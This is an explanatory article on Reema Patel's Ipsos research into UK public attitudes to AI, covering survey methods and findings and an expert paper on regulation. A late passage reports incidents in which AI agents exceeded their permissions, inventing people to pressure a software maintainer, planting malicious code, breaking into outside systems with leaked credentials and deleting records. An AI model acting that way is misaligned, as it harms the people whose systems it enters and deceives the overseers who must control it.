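# Reema Patel's research at Ipsos on public attitudes to AI

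## What did Reema Patel do at Ipsos, and how was the research carried out?

Reema Patel is a UK researcher who specialises in involving the public in decisions about data and technology. Patel joined the British arm of Ipsos, an international market research company, in January 2022 as head of deliberative engagement, and still held the post in 2024. Deliberative engagement is research in which members of the public learn about an issue, question specialists and discuss trade-offs before giving their views. During this period Ipsos surveyed the public about AI, interviewed experts on how to develop it responsibly, and ran workshops on who should have access to health data for AI research, though Patel is named on only part of this work.

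Patel had earlier worked in public engagement, policy and communications at the Royal Society of Arts, the participation charity Involve and the New Local Government Network. Patel then co-founded the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body on data and AI, and helped build a team of more than 20 people over four years. Patel's projects at the institute covered facial recognition, contact tracing and the sharing of NHS data with companies.

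According to Daily Research News Online's *Ipsos MORI Hires Public Engagement Specialist* (10 January 2022), Patel's new job was in the Qualitative Research and Engagement Centre at Ipsos MORI, as the UK business was then called, under Michelle Mackie. Patel was to work on deliberative studies for existing clients and help the company expand that service abroad. Research Live's *Ipsos Mori appoints new head of deliberative engagement in the UK* adds that Patel wanted the studies to address the policy dilemmas clients faced. AI was a fairly small part of the job. Ipsos' staff page, *Qualitative Research and Engagement Centre*, highlights Patel's leadership of citizens' councils on the economy and the cost of living.

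Patel's leaving date is less certain. Patel signed *Informing the 2024 Election Agenda*, an article published before that year's general election, as head of deliberative engagement at Ipsos. Later profiles from People Powered, a hub for participatory democracy, and NatCen, a social research organisation, both titled *Reema Patel*, describe the Ipsos job as a past role but give no end date. Patel now directs a consultancy, Elgon Social. Endole's *Elgon Social Research Limited* lists the company's incorporation date as 1 February 2022, only a few weeks after the Ipsos appointment, so its founding does not indicate when Patel left.

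### Who wrote what

Patel is credited on one Ipsos publication about AI, *Debating Responsible AI* (2023), a paper based on interviews with ten UK experts. "Responsible AI" is a disputed term for developing and using AI with regard to its effects on people and society. Patel wrote the paper with Daniel Cameron, Chantal d'Offay and Rachel Phillips. The four names are listed alphabetically, so their order doesn't indicate who did most of the work. Cameron and Patel worked in public affairs, and d'Offay and Phillips in corporate reputation.

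Ipsos released a set of survey charts, *Public attitudes to AI* (2023), alongside the paper. The charts carry the company's name but list no author or contact. The four authors cite the survey's results several times, but nothing in the charts shows that Patel helped design or run the survey.

Cameron and Nathan Bransden are the contacts for Ipsos' *Navigating the AI Transition* (2025). Cameron also co-wrote a 2025 report on trust in AI with seven others, for which Ipsos polled 3,727 adults on behalf of the Tony Blair Institute, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust in AI*. Ipsos had published *Public Trust in AI*, a report for policymakers and regulators, in 2024. Its page *Artificial intelligence* lists Cameron, Jamie Douglas and Trinh Tu, the managing director of Ipsos Public Affairs, as leaders of its work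 in the field.

Different people are named on Ipsos' research on data. *NHS AI Lab Public Dialogue on Data Stewardship* (2022) reports on four workshops about access to health data. Data stewardship means the arrangements for deciding who may use data, for what purpose and under whose oversight. The report's acknowledgements and contact page name no Ipsos staff, but the company's web page about the project, *Understanding how the public feel decisions should be made...*, lists Michelle Mackie and Emily Weigold as authors. Maggie Pollok and Ciaran Mulholland of Ipsos Scotland wrote up a separate set of workshops in *Public perspectives on access to health data by non-traditional researchers* (2022).

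Patel did influence the NHS project indirectly. Ipsos used a five-level framework from the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Participatory Data Stewardship* to set out how far the public can take part in governing data. *Reema Patel*, a profile from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP), lists her as a co-author of that report.

Patel is publicly linked to one other data project. The Legal Education Foundation, a charity, commissioned Ipsos to study what people think about outside organisations using court records. Patel and a colleague, Jennifer Gisborne, presented the research at the Institute for Government's *Data Bites #32*. The presentation shows that Patel was involved in the project, though it is weaker evidence than a byline.

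### The panel survey

Ipsos ran its 2023 AI survey on KnowledgePanel, an online panel it set up in August 2020. It recruits members by picking addresses at random from a national postcode file. Many other online panels consist of volunteers, so nobody can calculate a given person's chance of being included. Ipsos explains in a client brochure, *UK KnowledgePanel* (2022), that each selected household gets three mailings and that up to two people aged 16 or over can join. About 4% of UK households have no internet access; Ipsos gives those that join a tablet and a basic connection.

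For each survey, Ipsos draws a random sample of panellists, gives them a week to respond and sends two reminders. It then weights the answers so that people from groups with a lower chance of selection or a lower response rate count for more.

Between 14 and 20 September 2023, 5,098 people answered the AI survey. They chose from fixed options to say how much they knew about AI, how comfortable they were with each of 14 uses, and whether regulation was keeping pace. The results are percentages for the adult population and for groups within it, such as men and women. In a simple random sample of that size, the error due to chance would be at most about 1.4 percentage points 19 times out of 20. Weighting usually widens this margin somewhat.

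That margin doesn't account for the households that never answered the letters. Ipsos advertises a completion rate of 60–70%, but this covers only people who had already joined the panel. In a report from a roundtable on survey methodology, the Royal Statistical Society says falling response rates are an especially sharp problem in the UK, and are harder to handle when some groups respond less than others. The panel's profile is similar to national statistics on key demographics, according to the technical report for a government survey that used the same panel in June 2023, *Survey of public perceptions of fraud, error and debt*. But a panel can match the country on age and region and still contain too many people who trust institutions or enjoy answering questions online.

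Another problem, more specific to AI, is that people can answer a fixed-choice question without having had an opinion beforehand, and most respondents in 2023 said they knew only a little about the subject. The percentages are a fair guide to first reactions, but they don't give people's reasons or show what the same people would think after considering the evidence for a few hours.

### The expert interviews

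The ten people interviewed for *Debating Responsible AI* came from nine organisations, including the communications regulator Ofcom, the Office for Statistics Regulation, the software company Palantir and several university centres. The interviews covered the meaning of responsible AI, its opportunities and risks, and regulation. Interviews of this kind are usually semi-structured, meaning the interviewer brings a list of topics but also follows up whatever seems worth pursuing. The paper describes the main themes, with quotations.

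This method works well for finding out what arguments specialists make and where they disagree, but it gives little indication of how common each argument is. The ten experts were not a random sample, and the authors write "experts", "many experts" or "some experts" without giving numbers, so a reader cannot tell whether two people made a point or nine.

The interviewees also spoke anonymously. That may have made them franker, but readers can't tell whether a remark about regulation came from a regulator or from a company that would have to comply. Ipsos cautions that the findings rest on its own analysis and may not represent the views of the participants or their employers. The group was also fairly small, and one of the nine organisations was the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, where Patel is an associate fellow, according to Ipsos' staff page. Such overlaps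 are hard to avoid in a young field.

### The public dialogue

A public dialogue is a series of deliberative workshops, usually commissioned by a public body, whose report informs a policy decision but does not bind it. Ipsos had published its own manual for such projects before Patel arrived, Ipsos MORI's *Deliberative Engagement Best Practice Guide*. The guide divides the process into three elements:

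- **Learning.** Participants hear from specialists and from each other, and get to know the evidence and the main points of view.
- **Deliberation.** They work through the dilemmas together, including from the position of people who are not in the room.
- **Decision-making.** They draw collective conclusions, often as recommendations that they can rank or vote on. Consensus is optional.

Much of the guide's advice covers preparation before participants meet. The commissioning body and the researchers need to agree on a question that involves a real trade-off, and establish what the public's answer can change and what is already fixed. They should start early enough that the decision is still open. An advisory board with a range of views should scrutinise the project. Recruiters then assemble a group that mirrors the wider population, perhaps with extra places for minorities whom the policy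 would affect most. Citizens' juries, which have 10 to 20 members, and citizens' assemblies, which have around 50 to 100, follow the same broad pattern and end in recommendations. The commissioning body should then explain what it has done with the results, whether or not it accepts them.

The NHS AI Lab dialogue is an example of this approach. A recruitment agency signed up 55 people to quotas agreed with the Lab, including quotas for how worried people were about the NHS using health data, and 47 completed the process. They attended four three-hour Zoom workshops in July 2022 and were paid £60 for each. The total of 12 hours was a little short of the 15 to 30 that Ipsos MORI recommends. According to the report's appendices, 27 of the 47 came from ethnic minorities and 18 had a long-term health condition. Both figures may have been deliberate departures from the make-up of the country, and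 they are at least consistent with the guide's advice on extra places.

Facilitators began the first workshop by asking participants to write down whatever came to mind when they heard "health data for research". Specialists then gave talks. Next, in groups of about six, participants discussed two example projects. One involved a technology company and eye scans, and the other involved university researchers and the causes of dementia and stroke. Facilitators asked how acceptable each project was, what would make people more comfortable with it, and who should decide. Later workshops covered competing ways of making such decisions. Note takers transcribed the discussions, and the researchers grouped them into themes. In the last workshop, participants amended a draft set of principles.

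The discussions show which considerations people raise when they reason about an issue, and which they give up when two conflict. Ipsos is clear that 47 people cannot show how widespread a view is. The setting also matters, because the database under discussion was hypothetical and some participants confused decisions about access to data with decisions about patients' care. Facilitators were not asked to correct such misunderstandings, and the researchers treated them as findings. By design, participants are no longer typical of the public after 12 hours of talks and discussion, so their conclusions do not predict how the country would react to a policy.

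### Who sets the question

Ipsos is a commercial agency that works for large companies and for many government departments and public bodies. Its public affairs staff, who numbered more than 300 by 2023, carry out research commissioned by public-sector clients. The client therefore has a large say in what members of the public discuss in a commissioned project.

The NHS AI Lab and Sciencewise, a government-funded programme that supports public dialogue on science, paid for the NHS dialogue, and the Lab set its objectives. The Lab wanted to compare ways of managing access to health data and to use the findings to shape a research competition it was planning. Neither the objectives nor the main question covered whether the NHS should open its data to AI research at all. Participants could still object to particular uses, and some were wary of companies.

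As safeguards, an oversight group reviewed the materials and an outside evaluator followed the project. The group included members from the British Medical Association, the data protection regulator and the privacy campaign medConfidential. It was not fully separate from the project, since its chair, Natalie Banner of Genomics England, also gave the opening talk on the uses and risks of health data.

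Neither the expert paper nor the 2023 survey charts name a client, so Ipsos probably chose those questions itself, without pressure from a client. It still faced a milder commercial pressure, because it sells research and advice on AI and publications like these help to advertise those services.

The choice of client also affects whether anyone acts on the findings. The client for the court records study was a charity, which did not have the power to change the rules. Tim Davies of the campaign group Connected by Data evaluated the project in *Justice Data Matters 2022*, drawing on ten interviews and the project's documents. He judged the method credible and the facilitators experienced, but found limited buy-in from decision makers, who tended to regard the report as "interesting" rather than "influential".

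## What did the Ipsos surveys find about trust, risk and regulation?

Ipsos surveyed UK adults in two waves, with 5,098 respondents in September 2023 and 5,150 from the same panel on 21–27 March 2024. More people saw AI as a risk than as an opportunity, though they were comfortable with many particular uses. *Public Trust in AI*, Ipsos's 2024 report, mixes figures from the two waves and labels some of them unclearly, so the wave and sample behind each figure need checking.

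### Knowledge and use

Nearly everyone had heard of AI, but in September 2023 Ipsos found that only 25% said they knew at least a fair amount about it (33% of men and 17% of women). In March 2024 the figure was 26%. People rated their own knowledge, so part of the gap between men and women may reflect confidence rather than knowledge.

The one-point rise is too small to count as a change, and Ipsos also concluded that knowledge had not shifted meaningfully. In a simple random sample, the margin of error for a percentage is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the fraction of people giving an answer and n is the sample size. The maximum margin of 1.4 points for the 2023 sample assumes that p is 0.5; at 25% the margin is about ±1.2. The difference between two waves includes the error of both, so its margin here is about ±1.7 points before weighting.

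Use of generative AI (tools such as ChatGPT that produce text or images) was low in both waves. In March 2024, 11% of adults used it very or fairly often in their personal lives, and 63% did not use it at all. Among the 2,506 respondents in work, 12% used it often in their jobs. *AI skills for life and work*, a government survey on the same panel a few weeks earlier, found that 73% of 1,189 adults had used AI in the past month, but it counted AI of any kind in daily life, which could include a phone's route planner.

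### Who gains and who loses

In September 2023 Ipsos asked its 5,098 respondents whether ten groups would benefit or lose out from AI. Just over half expected business (53%) and patients (52%) to benefit. More people expected government and the public sector to benefit (38%) than to lose out (21%). For workers and older people, more expected them to lose out than to benefit, by 59% to 13% for unskilled workers, 49% to 22% for skilled workers and 44% to 21% for older people.

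People were less worried about their own jobs. In March 2024, Ipsos found that only 7% of the 2,506 workers thought AI would mostly or completely replace roles like theirs within three to five years, though 71% expected such roles to use it. These answers are compatible with the earlier ones, since workers can lose out through lower pay without losing their jobs. People may also be more optimistic about themselves than about others.

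The March 2024 figures on risk and opportunity were:

| AI's effect on | More of a risk | As much an opportunity as a risk | More of an opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | 53% | 29% | 11% |
| UK society | 39% | 37% | 19% |
| The UK economy | 33% | 36% | 23% |
| Public services | 32% | 35% | 26% |

The chart lists the September 2023 sample as its base, almost certainly by mistake. Some of its figures differ slightly from those in the 2023 charts, which did not cover public services, and the text beside it compares the results with September 2023. National security was the only area where a majority called AI mainly a risk. Over a third saw risk and opportunity as equal for society, the economy and public services, so "more of a risk than an opportunity" describes the balance of opinion there, not a majority view.

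### Comfort depends on the use

Ipsos asked how comfortable people were with 28 uses of AI, 14 in the September 2023 wave (5,098 adults) and the other 14 in the March 2024 wave (5,150 adults). The 2024 report puts all 28 in one chart, and comparing it with the 2023 chart shows which uses came from each wave. The net score below is the percentage who were comfortable minus the percentage who were uncomfortable.

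| Use of AI | Wave | Comfortable | Uncomfortable | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing traffic to improve its flow | Sept 2023 | 66% | 13% | +53 |
| Identifying people on CCTV | March 2024 | 60% | 21% | +39 |
| Helping to diagnose disease from test results | March 2024 | 56% | 24% | +32 |
| Identifying people likely to commit fraud | Sept 2023 | 35% | 37% | −2 |
| Recommending treatments from patient data | Sept 2023 | 36% | 41% | −5 |
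| Helping to answer routine queries to GPs | March 2024 | 30% | 49% | −19 |
| Deciding whether to lend money | Sept 2023 | 26% | 48% | −22 |
| Assessing eligibility for welfare benefits | Sept 2023 | 22% | 54% | −32 |
| Directing political content and advertising | Sept 2023 | 10% | 67% | −57 |

Ipsos concluded that people are open to AI when it assists humans and has clear benefits, but not when it replaces human judgement in high-stakes decisions. This fits the difference between diagnosis and welfare, but it fits the GP result less well. Routine queries are fairly low-stakes, and the chart's description mentions freeing GPs for more complex cases, yet the net score was −19. Perhaps people want to talk to a person when they are ill, or have had bad experiences with chatbots.

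The wording could also explain some of the pattern, because "help diagnose" sounds milder than "assess whether someone is entitled". We can't easily tell how much, because the chart labels don't reliably show what respondents read. For example, Ipsos described the same result on treatment recommendations with the words "analyse patient data" in 2023 and "help analyse" in 2024.

Views also varied by age. People aged 16 to 24 were much more comfortable than the over-75s with chatbots and AI in the media, but much less comfortable with AI in health and security.

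Ipsos advised policymakers to start with uses that have clear benefits and little perceived risk, and to move on to harder cases once these have worked. That is sensible advice for winning acceptance, but people's comfort with a use is a poor measure of its actual risk. The CCTV question gave known criminals and missing persons as its examples, and people might have answered differently if it had also mentioned that the system could misidentify someone.

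### Distrust of government and demand for rules

Trust also depended on who would be using AI. In March 2024, between 57% and 60% of respondents trusted hospitals and GPs a great deal or a fair amount to use it, with small differences between "safe" and "responsible" use. The figures were 51–53% for schools, 43–44% for the police and 36% for local councils. The UK government came last at 28–30%, and about two-thirds had little or no trust in it. Ipsos describes these as the views of the public, but gives the base as the 2,506 respondents in work. If that label is right, the figures leave out retired people and most others without a job. Including these people would probably not put the government ahead of hospitals, because the gap is so large.

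The figures on regulation come from all 5,098 adults in the September 2023 wave, though Ipsos used them again in 2024. Of these adults, 59% thought UK regulation was developing more slowly than AI, 11% thought it was keeping pace, 3% thought it was moving faster and 26% didn't know. Respondents also judged who was doing too little to regulate AI: 60% said the UK government was, 64% said governments working together internationally were, and 57% said technology companies were. Only 3% thought the UK government was doing too much.

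Most people don't trust the government with AI, but they can consistently want it to regulate AI more, because using AI and regulating it are different roles. A department that uses AI to assess benefit claims can make mistakes, or put saving money ahead of treating claimants fairly. A legislature or regulator limits what companies and departments may do. Distrust of the government as a user of AI can therefore be a reason to want rules, especially if courts or an independent regulator enforce them.

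Many people probably both distrust the government's use of AI and think it regulates too little. If about 66% hold the first view and 60% hold the second, at least 26% must hold both, because the two shares add up to 126%. This minimum is rough because the figures come from different survey waves and apparently different bases.

The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, surveyed 3,513 British adults in October and November 2024. Over 75% wanted the government or independent regulators, rather than private companies alone, to oversee AI safety, according to UKAuthority's *Survey shows concerns in public attitudes towards AI*. And 88% thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of a product that posed a risk of serious harm. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* (2025) adds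 that more than 70% said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, about ten points more than two years earlier.

These findings don't show which rules people want. Respondents who said "too little" could have been thinking of copyright, jobs, fake videos or the most powerful models, and people who think the government has been slow may also doubt that it would regulate well.

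### The extinction question

In September 2023 Ipsos also asked its 5,098 respondents how likely it was that AI would lead to the extinction of the human race. The answers were:

- 19% said likely.
- 18% said neither likely nor unlikely.
- 54% said unlikely.
- 9% didn't know.

Ipsos reported in its key takeaways that one in five people (19%) think extinction is likely. The heading above the chart added that most (54%) think it unlikely, and the expert paper stressed this majority view. Both statements are accurate, and 54% is a majority of all respondents, including those who took no side, even allowing for the margin of error. A fair summary needs both figures, because either one alone could make the public sound more alarmed or more reassured than it is.

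The question is also a crude measure of concern, because it gives no date and doesn't define "likely". Someone who put the chance of extinction at 10% would presumably answer "unlikely", but might still want the government to treat it as urgent. People who said they knew at least a fair amount about AI were more likely to have an opinion either way.

In a YouGov survey in December 2025, a much higher share of Britons, 75%, were concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity. People can worry about something they think unlikely, and a threat to humanity may fall well short of extinction, so the higher figure doesn't mean that belief in extinction had roughly quadrupled. YouGov also samples from a panel of volunteers rather than from randomly chosen addresses.

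### British opinion in 2025 and 2026

The best evidence of change comes from the poll Ipsos ran for the Tony Blair Institute from 30 May to 4 June 2025, a third wave on the same panel. In it, 34% said they knew at least a fair amount about AI, eight points more than in March 2024. That rise is about four times the margin of error for the comparison, so people's knowledge, or at least their confidence in it, had clearly grown. Use seems to have grown too. In the 2025 poll, 23% of workers used generative AI at work at least once a week, but the earlier waves asked about "very often" and "fairly often", so an exact comparison isn't possible.

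People had also become warier of AI. In Ipsos' *What the UK thinks about AI*, which summarises the 2025 wave, 59% saw AI as a risk to national security, 45% to society and 39% to the economy. Each figure was six points higher than in March 2024, an increase that is again well beyond sampling error.

Nationally, use of AI and worry about it rose together, which makes it harder to argue that people will come to trust AI once they have tried it. But within the 2025 wave, only 26% of those who used generative AI weekly at work saw it as a risk to society, compared with 56% of workers who had not used it in the past year. The Tony Blair Institute hopes that good experiences will build trust, but accepts that people who already like AI may also be quicker to use it. The Ada Lovelace and Turing surveys also found that concerns rose between 2022 and 2024, while views of AI's benefits stayed stable.

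The 2025 wave also asked people to choose between competing aims. In Ipsos' *UK public prefers cautious AI integration in public services*, 60% wanted the government to move cautiously, protecting jobs and giving people time to adapt, while 23% preferred rapid adoption. For deciding how urgently NHS patients need care, 52% favoured keeping humans in the lead and 38% supported using AI to speed up the process. 41% were comfortable with AI doing public-sector paperwork to save money, but only 32% were comfortable if it meant job losses.

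Attitudes to AI worsened again in 2026. Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026) reports that 62% of Britons felt nervous about products and services using AI and 29% felt excited, eight points fewer than the year before. The share who saw more benefits than drawbacks was 38%, down from 46% in 2023. These figures come from the AI Monitor, an international survey. Its 2024 edition covered only online adults under 75, so the figures are not comparable with the KnowledgePanel results. Attitudes also worsened in a separate Ipsos series. In September, Ipsos (2026) found that 35% thought AI was having a positive impact on the world, seven points fewer than in 2025, and 49% disagreed.

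The change in views on regulation is less clear. Half of the 1,119 adults in a March 2026 Ipsos poll thought regulation was not keeping pace, compared with 59% in September 2023. Sampling error alone would not normally produce a nine-point fall, but Ipsos does not state how it recruited the 2026 sample, and differences in the sample or answer options could account for much of the fall. In the 2026 poll, 70% thought AI could drive unemployment and 68% thought it could concentrate power in large technology companies.

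Other organisations have also found that people use AI often but have little trust in it. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that half of Britons use AI every week, but only 18% of people in its December 2025 survey trusted AI systems to make decisions or take actions. In June 2026, the Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2026) found that 41% of adults did not think AI could have a positive impact on their lives. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five Britons are not fans of the big AI companies.

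Some of this unease now extends to the data centres that AI needs. Ipsos' *Over half of Britons oppose new data centres in their local area* (2026) reports a poll from 18–23 November in which 53% said they would oppose a new data centre near them and 16% said they would support one. Concerns included energy bills and the environment.

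## What did the expert study that Patel co-wrote say about regulating AI?

The Ipsos surveys showed that most people thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, but didn't show what they wanted it to do. *Debating Responsible AI*, the paper Patel co-wrote, discusses this in more detail. It came out in November 2023, the month the UK hosted an international AI Safety Summit, and Ipsos promoted it as echoing the summit's key insights. But the summit focused on the safety of "frontier" AI (the most advanced models), while the ten people interviewed for the paper were more worried about bias, privacy, jobs and misinformation. Their priorities were closer to those of the AI Fringe, a series of events held alongside the summit to widen the discussion.

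The paper mixes anonymous quotations with the authors' summary, usually phrased as "experts think", and the two don't always match. For instance, Ipsos writes that experts broadly divide responsibility between "solution owners", who develop AI, and "challenge owners", the industries that use it. But the interviewee quoted on this introduces the terms with "what I call", so they may well be one person's vocabulary.

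### What "responsible AI" means

The authors found no consensus on what responsible AI means, in theory or in practice. People in the field use "safe", "ethical" and "responsible" sometimes interchangeably and sometimes for different purposes.

According to the study, the experts wanted a socio-technical approach, which means judging an AI system by its economic, political and social effects as well as its performance. For example, a socio-technical review of a recruitment tool would cover whose jobs it replaces and whether rejected applicants can challenge the result, as well as how accurately it ranks applicants. One interviewee recommended asking economic questions, such as who is developing a technology and what incentives they have, because debates about ethics tend to miss them.

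If responsibility depends on effects like these, there is a good case for letting the people affected help define it. According to Ipsos, some interviewees wanted the definition to draw on community representatives and "diverse publics" as well as developers and academics. One said that powerful people who talk about responsible AI usually mean "We are doing the responsible thing, don't worry we'll take care of it", and called this antidemocratic. This interviewee thought an inclusive approach would start by admitting that nobody yet knows all the issues. Patel has argued for public participation elsewhere, but the paper does not show who drafted this passage.

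Some interviewees went further and, in the authors' words, found the discussion of ethics "too elitist". One complained that ethics research centres had plenty of money while people neglected politics, which is about "who gets what and how". Ethics reviewers might find that a system treats everyone consistently and uses their data with consent, but never consider whether it could shift money and power towards those who already have most of both. This is a strong objection to how many companies use ethics, but a weaker one to ethics itself, since the fair distribution of wealth and power is one of its oldest subjects.

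### Four features of regulation

The interviewees also had practical reasons for wanting regulation. One said that most organisations developing or adopting AI will only do what the law compels them to. Another argued that rules let innovation happen in an orderly and safe way. Ipsos groups the suggestions under four headings. The grouping appears to be the authors' own, and they present it as considerations, not a finished proposal.

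The first is **shared principles**. The experts usually thought the government should set these, with industry and the public helping to decide priorities and red lines. The authors say that principles limited to safety would be too narrow, and one interviewee wanted regulators to consider how AI affects markets and political systems. Another wanted "hard lines" that nobody may cross and asked whether altering cells to extend human life should be one of them. The authors accept that agreeing on principles will be difficult when the public, businesses and policymakers all understand so little about AI.

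The second is **tailoring to context**, because the same technology can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another. An interviewee pointed out that a mistake by Google Maps sends someone to the wrong address, whereas a diagnostic system could miss a cancer. The authors also wanted rules that could adapt as the technology changes. They prioritized bias in decision-making, and wanted regulators to deal with it before public bodies come to depend on AI.

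The third is **legal clarity, accountability and redress**. Redress means a way for people to get a wrong decision corrected or receive compensation. One interviewee thought it was no use trying to regulate whether a company is ethical, and instead wanted organisations to declare when and how they use AI and to have it tested. The authors add that people may not know that an AI system has harmed them, so someone has to monitor the effects. Some interviewees thought this should include talking to the groups affected. Organisations that buy AI often lack the expertise to check a model themselves and need independent assurance that it meets agreed standards.

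Several interviewees suggested impact assessments, in which an organisation examines the likely effects of a system before introducing it. One thought that doing these properly and publishing the results would "get a long way". Another considered them vital but warned that the answers would be "chronically uncertain". Assessments also do little good if nobody has to act on a bad result. In a later review of frameworks and toolkits, Responsible AI UK, one of the nine organisations that took part in the study, warned of a false sense of security from "checkbox compliance" (RAIUK, 2025).

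The fourth is **international reach**. AI companies work across borders, so many interviewees wanted countries to agree on standards. The authors concluded that a comprehensive global system was not achievable in the short term, and interviewees disagreed about whether it would be desirable in the long term. Some wanted a basic international standard like the one in aviation. One was happy for countries to make their own rules as long as an international body could shut AI systems down.

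The four features sometimes conflict. A company needs a precise rule to know whether it is complying, but a precise rule is harder to apply to a use of AI that nobody foresaw. Patel and her co-authors want both clarity and flexibility, and say little about which should take priority. Much of the interviewees' disagreement about Europe and the UK came from this trade-off.

### The EU's risk tiers and the UK's sectors

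The EU AI Act, still a draft at the time of the interviews, sorts uses of AI into tiers of risk and applies stricter rules to the higher ones. In a March 2023 white paper, the UK government had instead set out five broad principles, including fairness and redress, and left existing regulators to apply them in their own sectors.

Ipsos reports that the experts generally welcomed the EU's overall approach. One praised it as values-based and compared it with GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which had made companies accountable for how they use personal data. Another thought the EU had fixed its risk levels centrally and too early, and doubted they would work in practice. This expert preferred the UK's flexibility, but was speaking from memory and assumed that the EU could change the list. Ipsos also reports a concern that foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies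 build products, are hard to assign to a risk level because their risk depends largely on what people later use them for.

The UK's approach had some support because regulators could judge AI within the fields they already knew. The drawbacks were that some uses fall outside every regulator's remit, and that some regulators have far more staff and expertise than others. According to the Responsible Technology Institute's *AI Governance*, the Oxford researchers Marina Jirotka and Keri Grieman similarly warned in 2025 that a lack of clarity in the UK's strategy could overburden individual sectors.

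The authors don't choose between the two systems. The choice depends largely on who is better placed to foresee a risk. Risk tiers require lawmakers to identify dangerous uses in advance, while a sector-based system relies on each regulator noticing them as they arise and having the powers to respond.

### Known harms and existential risk

Ipsos divides the risks of AI into known or emerging ones, such as biased algorithms and misinformation, and ones that are unknown or have yet to emerge, such as mass job losses and the end of humanity. The authors say the experts wanted to prioritize the known risks in the short term. Besides misinformation, they list regulation that lags behind the technology, people's loss of control over decisions, invasive use of data, and opaque decisions made at scale.

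The main argument was that these harms were already happening and could spread across society. A second was that attention is limited. One interviewee thought some people should work on the "terminator scenario", but worried that policymakers would overlook the possibility of a million people losing their jobs in a short time. According to another quotation, a machine uprising gets more attention than it deserves because the idea is familiar. Interviewees also thought history could help with the nearer problems, and one recalled how radio had helped fascism spread.

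The distinction is less clear than it looks. The interviewee's example of a neglected problem was mass unemployment, which the authors put in the same category as human extinction. They also write that experts typically see existential risks as real but less immediate, but a few pages later they say experts differ on how likely these risks are to be a real issue. They say the public generally shares the experts' attitude, because most people in the Ipsos survey thought extinction was unlikely, but someone can think a risk is unlikely and still consider it a high priority.

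Like these ten people, a House of Lords committee wanted more attention to near-term risks, both security and societal, as well as to opportunities. In February 2024 it concluded that the government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024).

The case for acting earlier on severe risks is that some mistakes cannot be undone. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, notes that "open-weight" models, which anyone can download, are difficult to control once a company has released them. Because nobody can recall such a model, waiting for evidence of harm is a poor policy. The committee found ten gaps in the UK's protections, including the absence of safety evidence before release and the lack of powers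 to restrict or halt a model's deployment.

The committee also rejected the choice between the two concerns. It recommended laws against known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, and three other measures, and said that each had limitations on its own. Similarly, Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, addressed both deepfake fraud and AI agents that act beyond their instructions in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a statement to Parliament. Independent testing and incident reporting can help with both. The interviewees' worry about attention is still partly valid because ministers and regulators have limited time and staff, but that is a reason to set priorities rather than put off work on severe risks altogether.

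Events in 2026 tested the distinction. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models, describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in its *Incident Report* (2026). In ten of them, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip harmful code into publicly used software and invented several people to press a maintainer to accept the change. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safety filters, but nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone. AISI said that deception of this kind had been "largely theoretical" until recently.

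Anthropic (2026) reported four other incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it on. One model published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database. Another downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no goals beyond the assigned tasks and thought such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

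These incidents show that a risk can move from the authors' second category to their first in under three years, though they are not evidence that AI will cause human extinction. Anthropic acknowledged that its checks before release had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe, so a regulator that waited for a known harm would have started work after the break-ins. Ordinary precautions helped considerably in the AISI case, where a careful human reviewer stopped the malicious code. Such precautions are worth having whichever risk one puts first.

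### What ten interviews can establish

The paper has no methods section. It doesn't give the interview dates, the questions or how Ipsos chose the participants, so nobody could repeat the study or tell which draft of the EU Act an interviewee had in mind.

Ten interviews are still enough to support the claim that responsible AI has no agreed meaning, because disagreement among ten prominent specialists is itself a lack of consensus. They are much weaker evidence where the paper says "experts agree".

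The choice of participants probably influenced the points of agreement. Connected by Data campaigns for communities to have more say over data, and University College London's Department of Science and Technology Studies works in a field where socio-technical analysis is standard. People from these organisations were unlikely to want a purely technical definition that left out the public. But the points of agreement have some support from elsewhere in academia. Alayande and Hampton (2023), in *What will it take for AI to be used responsibly?*, also called for a shared definition based on society's values and for clear roles for everyone involved.

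Palantir was the only company on the list. No developer of frontier models took part, although OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were obvious candidates. These developers have a commercial interest in the rules, but they also knew things the other participants probably didn't, such as what their next models might do and how much testing was feasible before release. None of the nine organisations works mainly on catastrophic risk either. This matters most for the ranking of known harms above existential risk, because the people most likely to object to that ranking were largely absent. No trade unions took part, although jobs were one of the main concerns.

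### What regulators have done since

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and kept the risk tiers. It added separate duties for general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025, and gave the European Commission the power to amend the list of high-risk uses. These additions address two of the interviewees' criticisms, at least formally.

The UK has kept its sector-based approach. It still has no legislative framework for frontier AI, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted in November 2026. Redress also remains weak. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) lists a lack of effective remedy and uncertain legal liability among the problems with existing protections. According to Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026), that committee wants a new oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the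 whole AI supply chain.

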